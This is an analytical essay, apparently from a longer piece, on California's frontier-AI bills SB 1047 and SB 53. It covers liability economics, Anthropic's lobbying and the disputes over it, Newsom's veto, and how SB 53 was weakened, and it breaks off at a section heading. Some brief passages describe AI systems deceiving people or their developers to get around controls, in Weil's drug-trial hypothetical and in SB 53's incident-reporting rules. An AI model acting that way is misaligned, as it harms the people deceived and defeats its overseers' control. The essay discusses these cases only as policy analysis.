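Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should decide the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and the cost of running the system. The first gives Anthropic's position good support, and the fourth gives it some, because courts cost money only when somebody has been harmed. The critics' case depends on the second and third factors, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit.

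Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and spend too little on safety.

A companion model, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), makes this exact. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the company picks the *x* that minimises

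*x + p(x) · h*

Under strict liability, the company instead minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *y* is the company's assets and *q* is the chance that someone successfully sues it. The two formulas agree only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Once *h* is larger than *y*, making the disaster ten times worse has no effect on the company's decision.

In an example with invented numbers, a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society avoids $5 billion of expected harm, so the precaution is well worth buying. But a firm worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion. Its expected loss falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, and it won't spend $1 billion to save $0.5 billion. Counting the customers it would lose after a disaster doesn't change this, because the firm can't lose more than its full value.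 Its managers might still buy the precaution, but out of conscience or fear for their own lives rather than because of liability.

That calculation assumes strict liability. Anthropic's proposal and the final bill used a standard of reasonable care, and Shavell shows that this makes the judgment-proof problem milder, because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. If a court would regard the $1 billion precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it removes the firm's entire expected loss of $1 billion, so the firm breaks even. A firm worth more than $100 billion would buy the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would have to be worth more than $200 billion. This supports Anthropic's position, but it depends on a court recognizing the precaution as necessary and on somebody bringing a successful case. If the chance of both is one in two, the saving drops back to $0.5 billion.

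The table compares what different rules would do to the same $100 billion firm.

| Rule | What the firm expects to save by spending $1 billion | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | No |
| Reasonable care, if a court would demand this precaution | $1 billion | It breaks even |
| Compulsory insurance for the full harm, priced by the firm's precautions | $5 billion | Yes |
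| Compulsory insurance for the full harm, at the same price whatever the firm does | Nothing | No |
| Punitive damages after near misses | Up to $5 billion | Yes, if near misses are common enough |
| Injunction | Nothing, but a court can order it | Yes, if the state sues and wins |

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the risk in advance. If the risk is annual, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion a year, or $5 billion with the precaution, so the firm would save $5 billion by spending $1 billion. No insurer could credibly promise $1 trillion, but a policy for the first $300 billion would still cut the premium by $1.5 billion, which is more than the precaution costs.

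The firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Insurance also encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to take care than it had uninsured. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) also describes this danger. An insurer could probably check a sprinkler system more easily than the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.

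Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more hopeful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) surveys cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He recommends an insurance mandate covering only catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer owned by the few large developers, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, argued that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing after a disaster has no liability to insure.

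The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators owe after a radiation accident at the most insurance the industry can get. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can cause. Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the public can reasonably bear the remaining risk, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

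Weil's own remedy is to award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster. Courts couldn't collect for a disaster that bankrupted the developer, so he would have them charge for the risk beforehand. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial, where 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each victim to cover it.

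That sum is high enough only if the near miss was certain to happen and reach a court. When defendants sometimes escape liability, Shavell's rule is to divide the damages by the chance of their being held liable. Suppose the firm in the illustration has a one in ten chance of a near miss. Without the precaution, its expected harm to society is $10 billion, so the award would have to be $100 billion, all the firm owns. With the precaution, the award would be $50 billion. The firm would therefore save $5 billion on average and would buy the precaution. If near misses were any rarer, though, a firm without the precaution could not pay the full award either.

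Existing law is far from this. Weil acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times the actual harm. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek punitive damages and fine a developer after a fairly small accident. But for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, a first fine could not have exceeded $100 million, a twentieth of the punitive award in Weil's example, so anything close to that award would have had to come from punitive damages. Anthropic's July letter mentioned neither insurance nor punitive damages. Its liability clause covered only catastrophes, so it would not have applied to near misses.

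### Why economists usually want both

The early fines that legislators removed would not have solved the problem on their own. Under strict liability, a fine for skipping the precaution would have had to exceed $0.5 billion to change the firm's decision, even if the state was certain to impose it. The July text allowed a first fine that large only for a model whose computing power cost more than $5 billion. Under a reasonable-care rule, though, the firm already breaks even, so almost any fine would make the precaution worth taking.

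This is close to Shavell's general result. In his model, regulators don't know how dangerous each company is, so they set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Adding liability makes the more dangerous companies go beyond the standard, so the regulator can set it lower. Using both together is usually best. Liability alone is best only if companies are certain to face a lawsuit and able to pay for all the harm they cause. If they can pay for very little of it, liability adds nothing to regulation.

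Anthropic could fairly object that the regulator in Shavell's model knows how much good each precaution does and only lacks information about individual companies. A regulator that is wrong about what works might order expensive precautions that do nothing or that draw effort away from better ones. Supporters of the bill replied that a company that knew better could always do more than the state asked. That seems right as long as the required work doesn't use up the time of the few safety experts who would do the extra work.

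Shavell's model counts more clearly against Anthropic's argument that honest sceptics could skip precautions "at their own peril". Most of that peril would fall on other people. In Shavell's extension of the model, companies that underestimate a risk take even less care under liability, and a better-informed regulator can correct the mistake. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among the founders of AI companies, and thinks competition for market share also distorts how much the companies spend on safety.

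### What the state could have stopped in time

Under both Anthropic's proposal and the final bill, the state could have acted against an imminent danger. Such an exception could plausibly have applied to a developer that was about to release a model after its own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the danger would have been both known and close.

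If a developer barely tests its model, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, so the Attorney General can't show that harm is about to happen. Weak security can also persist for years before a theft without ever looking like an emergency. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, or the developer has published them, no court order will get every copy back.

The final text's power to seek injunctions reached further because it did not require an imminent danger. Developers had to take reasonable care, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order missing tests or delay a release. An injunction also avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a judge could order the firm in the illustration to buy the $1 billion precaution no matter how much it stood to lose in a disaster.

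But the Attorney General would have had to learn about the problem first. Published plans, audit reports and whistleblowers would have helped, though the bill no longer had a division to review the plans and reports. A judge would then have had to agree that the violation threatened irreparable injury, and the developer's lawyers would have pointed to any disagreement among experts about which precautions worked. If the science was as immature as Anthropic assumed, injunctions would have been harder to win too.

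Injunctions also deter less than fines do. The firm saves $1 billion if the state never notices that it skipped the precaution, and if the state does notice, the firm only has to spend the $1 billion it should have spent anyway. Its cheapest course is therefore to wait until the state notices. Early fines would have made waiting more expensive, so the wider injunction power did not fully make up for losing them.

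Anthropic's version would have covered fewer safety failures than the final bill. A company could have published a plan that left out the precaution, and followed that plan, without breaking any rule the state could enforce before a catastrophe was imminent.

### Which disasters liability can deter

Deterrence should work well against a disaster that a large developer could pay for, that investigators could trace to its model, and that a known precaution would have prevented. One example is a cyberattack that causes $600 million of damage because a large developer left out a standard safeguard. It would count as a catastrophe under SB 1047, the developer could afford the judgment, and its rivals' published plans would show what it should have done. For such harms, Anthropic's approach may well produce better precautions than a rulebook.

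Liability works less well as the harm becomes harder to trace. Terrorists might use several companies' models, or investigators might never find out who made a pathogen. Some causes are too indirect for any lawsuit. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) describes a developer that publishes details of its methods, which helps its rivals catch up and pushes the leading companies to take more risks. No court would make the first developer pay for what followed. Weil also doubts that anyone could sue successfully over AI-driven election interference.

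Liability has little effect on foreign developers with no assets in the country where the harm occurs, or on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits. California's early enforcement would have had much the same trouble with both, so neither is a good reason to prefer early enforcement to liability.

The critics' case is strongest for the largest disasters. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that if an AI system killed a million people, neither the developer nor any plausible insurance policy could pay the damages. An even worse disaster might leave no working courts to award them. He would rely on near misses to deter such risks, and admits that this fails if the first serious accident is also the worst, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. One reader of the July 2024 critique thought that whether liability would work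 depended on how fast AI improved. A developer worth $5 billion could pay for a few $1 billion disasters and learn from them, but if the first disaster cost $400 billion, liability would come too late for the developer to learn from it.

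## Whether Anthropic helped or hurt SB 1047's chances

SB 1047 never became law, so no company had to comply with the version that Anthropic helped to shape. But Anthropic may have changed the bill's chance of passing in 2024. Some critics say it tried to kill the bill while appearing to improve it. Its defenders say the bill couldn't have become law as it stood, and that Anthropic was trying to fix that. Public records settle part of this dispute, but the most serious allegations come from unnamed people who spoke to one campaigner.

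### The charge of procedural sabotage

Tegmark told Vox that Anthropic's proposed amendments, by giving every committee another chance to kill the bill, were "straight out of Big Tech's playbook".

Such a tactic could work because legislative leaders can send a California bill back to a policy committee for another hearing when amendments change what it covers. The 2024 session ended on 31 August, so a second round of hearings might have used up the remaining time. SB 1047 had also done well in the first round. According to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), the Senate passed it 32–1 in May, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0 on 18 June, followed by its Judiciary Committee 9–1 on 2 July.

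When Anthropic wrote its letter on 23 July, the bill had only the Assembly's Appropriations Committee and the final floor votes left to pass. Appropriations passed the amended bill on 15 August, and the full Assembly voted on it on 28 August. No policy committee considered the bill again, so the harm Tegmark predicted did not happen.

Anthropic's intentions are harder to judge, but the list of requests is weak evidence of sabotage. SB 1047 already dealt with employment, cloud computing, civil penalties and a new state agency, so almost any detailed set of changes would have fallen under several committees' jurisdiction. Many of the requests were for deletions, which leave a committee less to review. The timing looks worse for the company, because the policy committees could have considered the same list in the ordinary way if Anthropic had published it in the spring.

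An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the bill as it stood "could blunt America's competitive edge in AI development". The spokesperson said the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and drop approaches that couldn't adapt to a fast-changing technology. This explained why Anthropic wanted amendments but did not address the charge about committees. It also gave a safety-minded company's backing to an argument that the bill's outright opponents were making.

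### What Samin says happened inside the company

Samin made more serious allegations in a long post in November 2025. He withheld most of his sources' names to protect them. He says he reviewed supporting documents in some cases but doesn't specify which. The table separates the claims anyone can check from those that depend on his word.

| Samin's allegation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Leaders first told staff that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible and that Anthropic should push only for federal law | Anthropic has publicly stated a preference for federal law; only unnamed sources describe the internal argument |
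| Staff objected, and the company then reduced its opposition and sent the July letter | Unnamed sources |
| Leaders still kept trying to kill the bill | Tegmark's procedural charge; otherwise unnamed sources |
| Anthropic fought the customer checks for Amazon's sake | Anthropic did ask legislators to delete the checks; Amazon's influence is an inference |
| The company's opposition made some allied groups less willing to spend resources on the bill | Samin's word; he names no group |
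| Anthropic never formally supported the final bill | Its August letter, which anyone can read |

Checking some of Samin's claims helps in judging the rest. He is right about the August letter. He also writes that Anthropic opposed a requirement to develop safety and security protocols and wanted to remove the whistleblower protections, but the company's July letter kept that requirement and asked legislators to narrow the protections. In both cases he exaggerated a real request, and he may also have exaggerated what his sources told him.

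His explanation of the company's better conduct is also hard to test. He attributes anything Anthropic did to help the bill to pressure from its staff, and anything it did to hurt the bill to its leaders' real wishes, so hardly any public act could count against his explanation. Still, staff pressure is plausible, since employees of the major AI companies spoke out for SB 1047 and Anthropic recruits many people who worry about catastrophic risks. But this matters more for judging Anthropic's leaders than for judging the bill's chances, because Newsom received the same letter whatever had prompted it.

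Anthropic does prefer federal law. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the federal government was better placed to deal with frontier AI safety than "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would not wait for Washington to agree. Amodei had made much the same argument to Newsom in August 2024, writing that he doubted Congress would act in time. So by then, at least in public, the company did not treat its preference for federal law as a reason to reject a state bill. Its leaders may have believed this all along, or their staff may have talked them into it.

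The claim about Amazon is based on a conflict of interest. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells cloud computing, so the customer checks would have applied to it, while placing very little burden on Anthropic. But a company with no cloud investor could have objected to the checks on the same grounds that Anthropic gave. In August, after legislators had kept the checks, Anthropic told Newsom that such burdens were "likely to be manageable", so if Amazon did influence the company's position, that influence had limits.

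A member of Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as intended, replied to Samin's post. The researcher claimed to have a lot of non-public information that pointed in very different directions, and said that several of the citations came from people who had lied about Anthropic. The researcher didn't name those people or correct any specific fact about SB 1047. Outsiders can't see the evidence behind either account.

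### Was the original bill "non-viable"?

In another reply, a commenter addressed Samin's claims that Anthropic lobbied hard to water SB 1047 down, that it tried to kill the bill, and that only internal pressure made it behave better than other AI companies. The commenter rated these claims "complicated, false, and false", calling the first complicated because Anthropic's proposals would have replaced "a strong but non-viable bill" with a weaker but viable one, which Newsom then vetoed anyway.

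A sceptical reader asked how Anthropic's leaders could have been so confident that the original bill wasn't viable. The reader suggested that strong support from one of the three or so leading AI companies would have improved its chances, and that Anthropic could have said the bill was best as it was even if it expected to lose. The reader acknowledged that outsiders might be missing some context. The reply was that politics at this level does require expertise and a lot of specific context, but nobody in the exchange explained what that context was.

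There is little evidence from the legislature that the bill wasn't viable. Every committee and chamber that had voted on SB 1047 before Anthropic's letter had passed it by a wide margin. The softer text drew less support in the Senate, which passed it 29–9 in August after passing the earlier version 32–1 in May. This comparison is imperfect, because opponents had campaigned hard over the summer and the May text did not yet require audits. But if senators had been waiting for a milder bill, support would have risen.

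If the July text had died, it would most likely have been in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. California's appropriations committees put expensive bills on a "suspense file" and later decide on large batches of them in one quick hearing, where they can kill a bill by holding it. The Senate's committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file on 6 May and released it ten days later on a 5–0 vote, according to LegiScan. The Assembly's committee could have been less favorable to the bill in August. It released the bill with amendments, and no public document shows what it would have done without them.

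The governor vetoed the softened bill, so he probably would have vetoed the stronger July text too.

Wiener, the bill's author, did not publicly complain that Anthropic had forced him to amend it. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that he called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they built on significant changes he had already made for open-source developers. A legislator with a vote coming up has good reason to sound pleased, so his praise is weak evidence of what he would have preferred. His account does show that he had begun making concessions to others before Anthropic's letter.

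### A letter that stopped short of support

Amodei's 21 August letter to Newsom had the subject line "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)". Samin points out that guides to lobbying in California tell people to state their position in the subject line, with a phrase such as "support" or "request for signature". Without a stated position there, he says, the governor's staff won't file a letter as supportive, however warm it is. Anthropic had stated its position in the subject line of its July letter. Samin suspects the company left it out in August so it could tell Amazon it hadn't supported the bill and tell its own employees that it had.

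Beyond the omission in the subject line, Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic offered its list of pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision" and said it was "not certain" that the benefits outweighed the costs. Amodei also partly blamed the bill's proponents for how strong the opposition was, writing that until very late they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens. A year later, by contrast, the company supported California's next bill unambiguously, in a statement titled "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53".

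A less suspicious explanation is that Anthropic had promised in July to support the bill only if legislators made every change on its list, and they had refused several. Neither house had voted on the final text by 21 August, so Newsom didn't yet have a bill to sign. But the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom took another month to decide. A short note asking him to sign would have taken the company little effort, but Samin says it never sent a letter of support.

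The missing word probably didn't confuse Newsom's office. His advisers are unlikely to have overlooked a letter from the head of a leading AI company, and journalists didn't overlook it. Bloomberg's reporter wrote that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill (Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*). An account given after the veto by anonymous people from the campaign for the bill also said that Anthropic had come out in support in the end. The more important omission was a request that Newsom sign the bill, since without one, a governor weighing a veto could read the letter as permission to go either way.

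Some AI safety advocates welcomed the letter. One was "really happy" to see it and thought its concerns about overeager enforcement were fair, but wished Anthropic would endorse the bill and suspected that conflicts of interest were part of the reason it hadn't. Another found it hard to understand how a company that expected serious misuse within one to three years could oppose enforcement before harm occurred. Others were disappointed that the letter discussed only people misusing AI and not AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

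Even Samin thinks the letter did more good than silence would have. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were the only frontier developers comfortable with the bill, and Samin credits them with undermining the claim that it would be a disaster for the industry.

Amodei's letter helped most where it contradicted other companies. Besides calling the burden manageable, he wrote that the amendments had greatly reduced his worries about innovation. On the same day, OpenAI came out against the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Amodei's doubts about Congress directly countered that argument. Wiener made the same case, pointing to Congress's failure to act on data privacy and social media, as Fortune (2024) reported.

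### Who else was for and against

The amendments did not win over the bill's most powerful opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it, Ghaffary reported. Some of Newsom's fellow California Democrats also opposed it, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Congressman Ro Khanna and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. On the day the committee announced its amendments, a group of the state's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*.

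The bill's supporters were a strange mix. Musk endorsed it shortly before the Assembly vote, calling it a "tough call". The Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it, mostly out of a wider distrust of AI. A fairly worded poll that both sides had worked on together found Californians in favour by 62 percent to 25.

The bill passed the Assembly 49–15. Ghaffary reported the vote as 41–9 that day, probably from an early count, since Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so either count was enough to leave the decision to Newsom.

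### Newsom's reasons and Anthropic's requests

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to which models it covered and to the evidence behind it. He did not single out the fines, audits, whistleblower rules or developers' liability, which had taken up most of Anthropic's July letter.

| Newsom's objection | What Anthropic had asked for |
|---|---|
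| The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous | Let the state only raise the threshold, and exempt more fine-tuned models |
| It ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data | Nothing comparable |
| It applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system | Let developers choose their own precautions |
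| It lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing | Avoid fixed standards while the science was young |

The first objection, which Newsom put most forcefully, was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Anthropic, by contrast, had told him in August that it saw the focus on large developers as a merit. Its request on thresholds would have narrowed the law further.

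Newsom also disagreed with Anthropic's main argument for the amendments. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for "proactive guardrails" and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. His position on this resembled Tegmark's and Samin's. He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified, so he did not adopt OpenAI's main objection either.

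Newsom and Anthropic overlapped in their view of the science. Amodei had told Newsom that the best answer to fast-moving technology was "very adaptable regulation", and Newsom wrote that adaptability was critical for a technology "still in its infancy". Many people were making this argument in 2024, which weakens any claim that Anthropic supplied Newsom with it. The two men also drew different conclusions from it. Amodei thought a law could be adaptable if it required a safety plan without dictating the contents, and believed the amended bill largely did this. Mowshowitz replied that SB 1047 was already about as flexible as a law could be while remaining so hard to use destructively.

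Amodei and Newsom also drew different conclusions from the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was then preparing guidance on national security risks. Amodei expected California to use the guidance in its own rules. Newsom cited the institute's work as an example of the evidence that should come before a law like SB 1047.

Many of the bill's supporters thought Newsom's reasons were a pretext. The leading complaint in his veto message was that SB 1047 left small models alone, and they had never met anyone who opposed it for that reason. Opponents had worried that the bill might reach small developers, and supporters had readily offered guarantees that it wouldn't. Some suspected that Newsom was repaying Silicon Valley donors who had helped him defeat a 2021 recall attempt. That is speculation, though it fits with his choice of a complaint that neither side had been making.

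After the veto, the bill's sponsors were angry at Newsom. In a California State Senate press release, Calvin called the decision "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" and did not mention Anthropic. He may have wanted to stay on good terms with a company whose help he would need for the next bill. Still, his statement is no evidence that the sponsors blamed Anthropic for the defeat.

### What the veto can and cannot show about softening a bill

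If Newsom meant what he wrote, the amendments did almost nothing to persuade him to sign the bill. They addressed none of his objections to the bill's scope, and he might have slightly preferred an earlier version with more proactive enforcement. If his reasons were a pretext, the obstacle was pressure from the industry and from his political allies. Amendments could have reduced that pressure only by winning opponents over, and Anthropic was the only leading developer whose position they visibly changed, from conditional support to a cautious letter.

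The softened version of SB 1047 failed, and the legislature never sent Newsom the stricter July text. On either reading, then, the bill's history does not show a strict bill failing where a softened one would have passed.

Newsom would most likely have vetoed the July text too. Both versions covered only the largest models, so he could have written much the same veto message about either. The July text was also stricter, which would have given the industry more to attack, and Anthropic might have opposed it or stayed neutral. Anthropic's amendments therefore probably had almost no practical effect on the law in 2024.

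The amendments may still have helped the bill reach Newsom. They could have satisfied an Appropriations Committee that would otherwise have held it, and they gave undecided legislators a reason to think Wiener had listened to the industry. This is the best argument that Anthropic helped, but it depends on what a few committee members privately thought, and the early votes make it less likely, though they don't rule it out.

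Anthropic would probably have improved the bill's odds a little by asking Newsom to sign it. A second leading developer fully behind the bill would have made it harder to argue that the industry couldn't operate under it. But Newsom had already disregarded Musk, the actors' union and a large majority in the poll, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Pelosi opposed the bill. A plain endorsement from Anthropic might not have outweighed that opposition, but it was the most useful thing the company could still have done for the bill in September, and there is no public sign that it tried.

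## What SB 53 kept, what it dropped and who dropped it

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on how California should regulate frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had finished. At first the bill contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0. The group published its final report on 17 June, and on 8 July Wiener drew on it to add rules on safety frameworks.

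SB 53 ended up much weaker than SB 1047, and this happened in two stages. Wiener left several of SB 1047's strongest tools out of his July draft, and legislators cut others between 29 August and 5 September. The evidence about Anthropic's role differs for each stage.

### What "trust but verify" meant

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, quotes the working group's report at length. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would earn trust by disclosing how they test for risks and what they do about them, and by reporting serious incidents. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

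The group called third-party risk assessment "essential". It wrote that transparency alone was "not sufficient", because a developer can only disclose what it knows. It also recommended whistleblower protection for people who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

The group warned against using a company's size to decide whether to regulate it, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Committee staff summarised the group's main subjects as transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which models to cover. These did not include a duty of care or liability for disasters, which much of the 2024 dispute had been about.

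Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its chief global affairs officer. The appointment invites suspicion, but the report he helped write recommended outside checks that Anthropic did not mention when it endorsed SB 53.

### The texts compared

The July column below includes the privacy committee's 16 July changes. FastDemocracy's bill history, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), shows no amendment after 5 September, so the 5 September text and the signed law share a column.

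| Provision | SB 1047 as enrolled, 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 on 5 September 2025 and as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | None |
| Liability after harm | Damages, including punitive damages; the quality of the safety plan counts | None added | None added |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026, covering the whole bill | Yearly from 2030, covering the developer's own plan | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
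| Shutdown ability | Required | Developers disclose whether they have it | Not mentioned |
| Injunctions | Attorney General may seek one for any violation | None for the state | None for the state |
| Fines | Up to 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats; only after harm or for imminent risk | $10,000 to $1 million, depending on intent and danger; $10 million for the worst repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
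| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; any theft of model weights counts | Same deadlines; theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury |
| Redacted material | Attorney General may demand full versions | Developers keep full versions for five years; auditors get access | Developers keep full versions for five years; no right of access for the state |
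| Whistleblowers | Employees; contractors' staff may use the developer's reporting channel | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Developers covered | Models costing over $100 million in computing power; a state agency updates the computing threshold | 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in yearly revenue; Attorney General may redefine | 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue; only the legislature may redefine |
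| Size of a catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures, from a single incident |

By July, SB 53 had already lost the standard of care, the liability provisions and the state's power to seek injunctions. Wiener's draft mentioned care only in its opening findings, which said safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" but placed no legal duty on them. Later cuts removed most of the verification and narrowed what developers had to report.

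### How the signed law works

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, protects the models' weights and responds to incidents. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. The developer may change the framework at any time, but must publish any major change within 30 days and give its reasons.

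With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The July text would also have made it publish assessments of models it used only internally. Under the signed law, it instead sends summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Legislators also dropped a July requirement to describe the safety plan "in specific detail".

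The September amendments also added some duties. In July, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties under the bill's main provisions, however powerful its model. The final text made frontier developers of every size report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the penalty clause names only large developers, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would apparently break the law without risking a fine.

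### Audits that lasted about six weeks

Wiener's draft of 8 July did not require audits. The privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that requirement on 16 July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee then passed the bill without a dissenting vote. Committee staff compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

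These audits would have been narrower than SB 1047's. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially followed its own plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to judge that. A developer with a weak plan would have passed if the plan was clear and the developer had substantially followed it. The developer would have had to give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the work, and the Attorney General would have received a short summary. Staff chose 2030 as the start date because the AI auditing industry was still young.

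Losing even this limited check matters because SB 53's most important enforcement power is the fine for failing to follow a published framework, and the state can't impose that fine unless it learns about the failure. An auditor would have looked for failures every year. Without one, the state depends largely on the company's own reports and on whistleblowers. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, including outside red-teamers, the testers companies hire to attack their models before release.

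### Fines and the price of a life

The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the $10 million cap had applied only to a developer that knowingly committed a dangerous violation more than once, and the cap for a first such violation was already $1 million.

The September text raised the maximum fine for lesser violations. Under the July text, a developer that accidentally published a harmless report late would have risked at most $10,000, and nothing if it corrected a first mistake within 30 days. A knowing violation that endangered nobody would have risked up to $100,000. The signed law applies the same $1 million cap to all violations, although the fine must reflect the severity. CalChamber and two technology trade associations, TechNet and CCIA, complained to the committee that a company could now be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

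The cap is still very low for the companies it covers. It equals 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer the state can fine, and a tenth of SB 1047's maximum first fine for the cheapest covered model. But SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for ignoring its own framework before anyone gets hurt, while SB 1047 as enrolled limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. SB 53 thus restored some of the pre-harm enforcement that SB 1047 had lost in August 2024.

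The San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum fine by the 50 casualties in the definition of a catastrophe and got $20,000 per life, though the definition counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The calculation shows how small the fine is next to the disasters the law is about, but it misdescribes the law. SB 53 fines developers for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow their own frameworks, not for causing deaths. A developer that did all of that would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model helped to kill 50 people. If it broke several rules, it could owe several fines.

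Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the newspaper that even a low fine sends a message to technology companies, and that without any financial penalty they would have no reason to comply.

### Stolen weights and the definition of a catastrophe

The July text of SB 53 required a developer to report any unauthorised access to its model weights within 15 days. Since 5 September, the text has required a report only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until somebody used the copy to hurt people. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers would not require a report either, because it covers only events that already count as critical incidents.

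Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that stealing a model's weights is dangerous in itself because a thief with full control of them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Tsalidis called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag". An early report could let the state warn other companies or prepare for an attack, while a report after the first deaths is mostly useful to investigators.

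The law is stricter about a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer must report this even if it has caused no harm, provided it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July text also required a report the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, but the final law does not.

The change to the catastrophe threshold, by contrast, made the law slightly broader, because developers have to plan for smaller disasters. Wiener's draft of 8 July set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot", and the committee's amendments of 16 July cut the number to 50. The committee's marked-up text shows the change in July, and an analysis of the 2 September version, in the California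 Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), already gives 50, although the Public Press dated the change to 5 September.

Neither number seems to be based on a calculation. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The $1 billion figure was already in the July draft and is twice the $500 million in SB 1047. Committee staff noted that New York's RAISE Act defined its risks similarly, but they did not explain the choice of amount.

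### Who asked for the cuts

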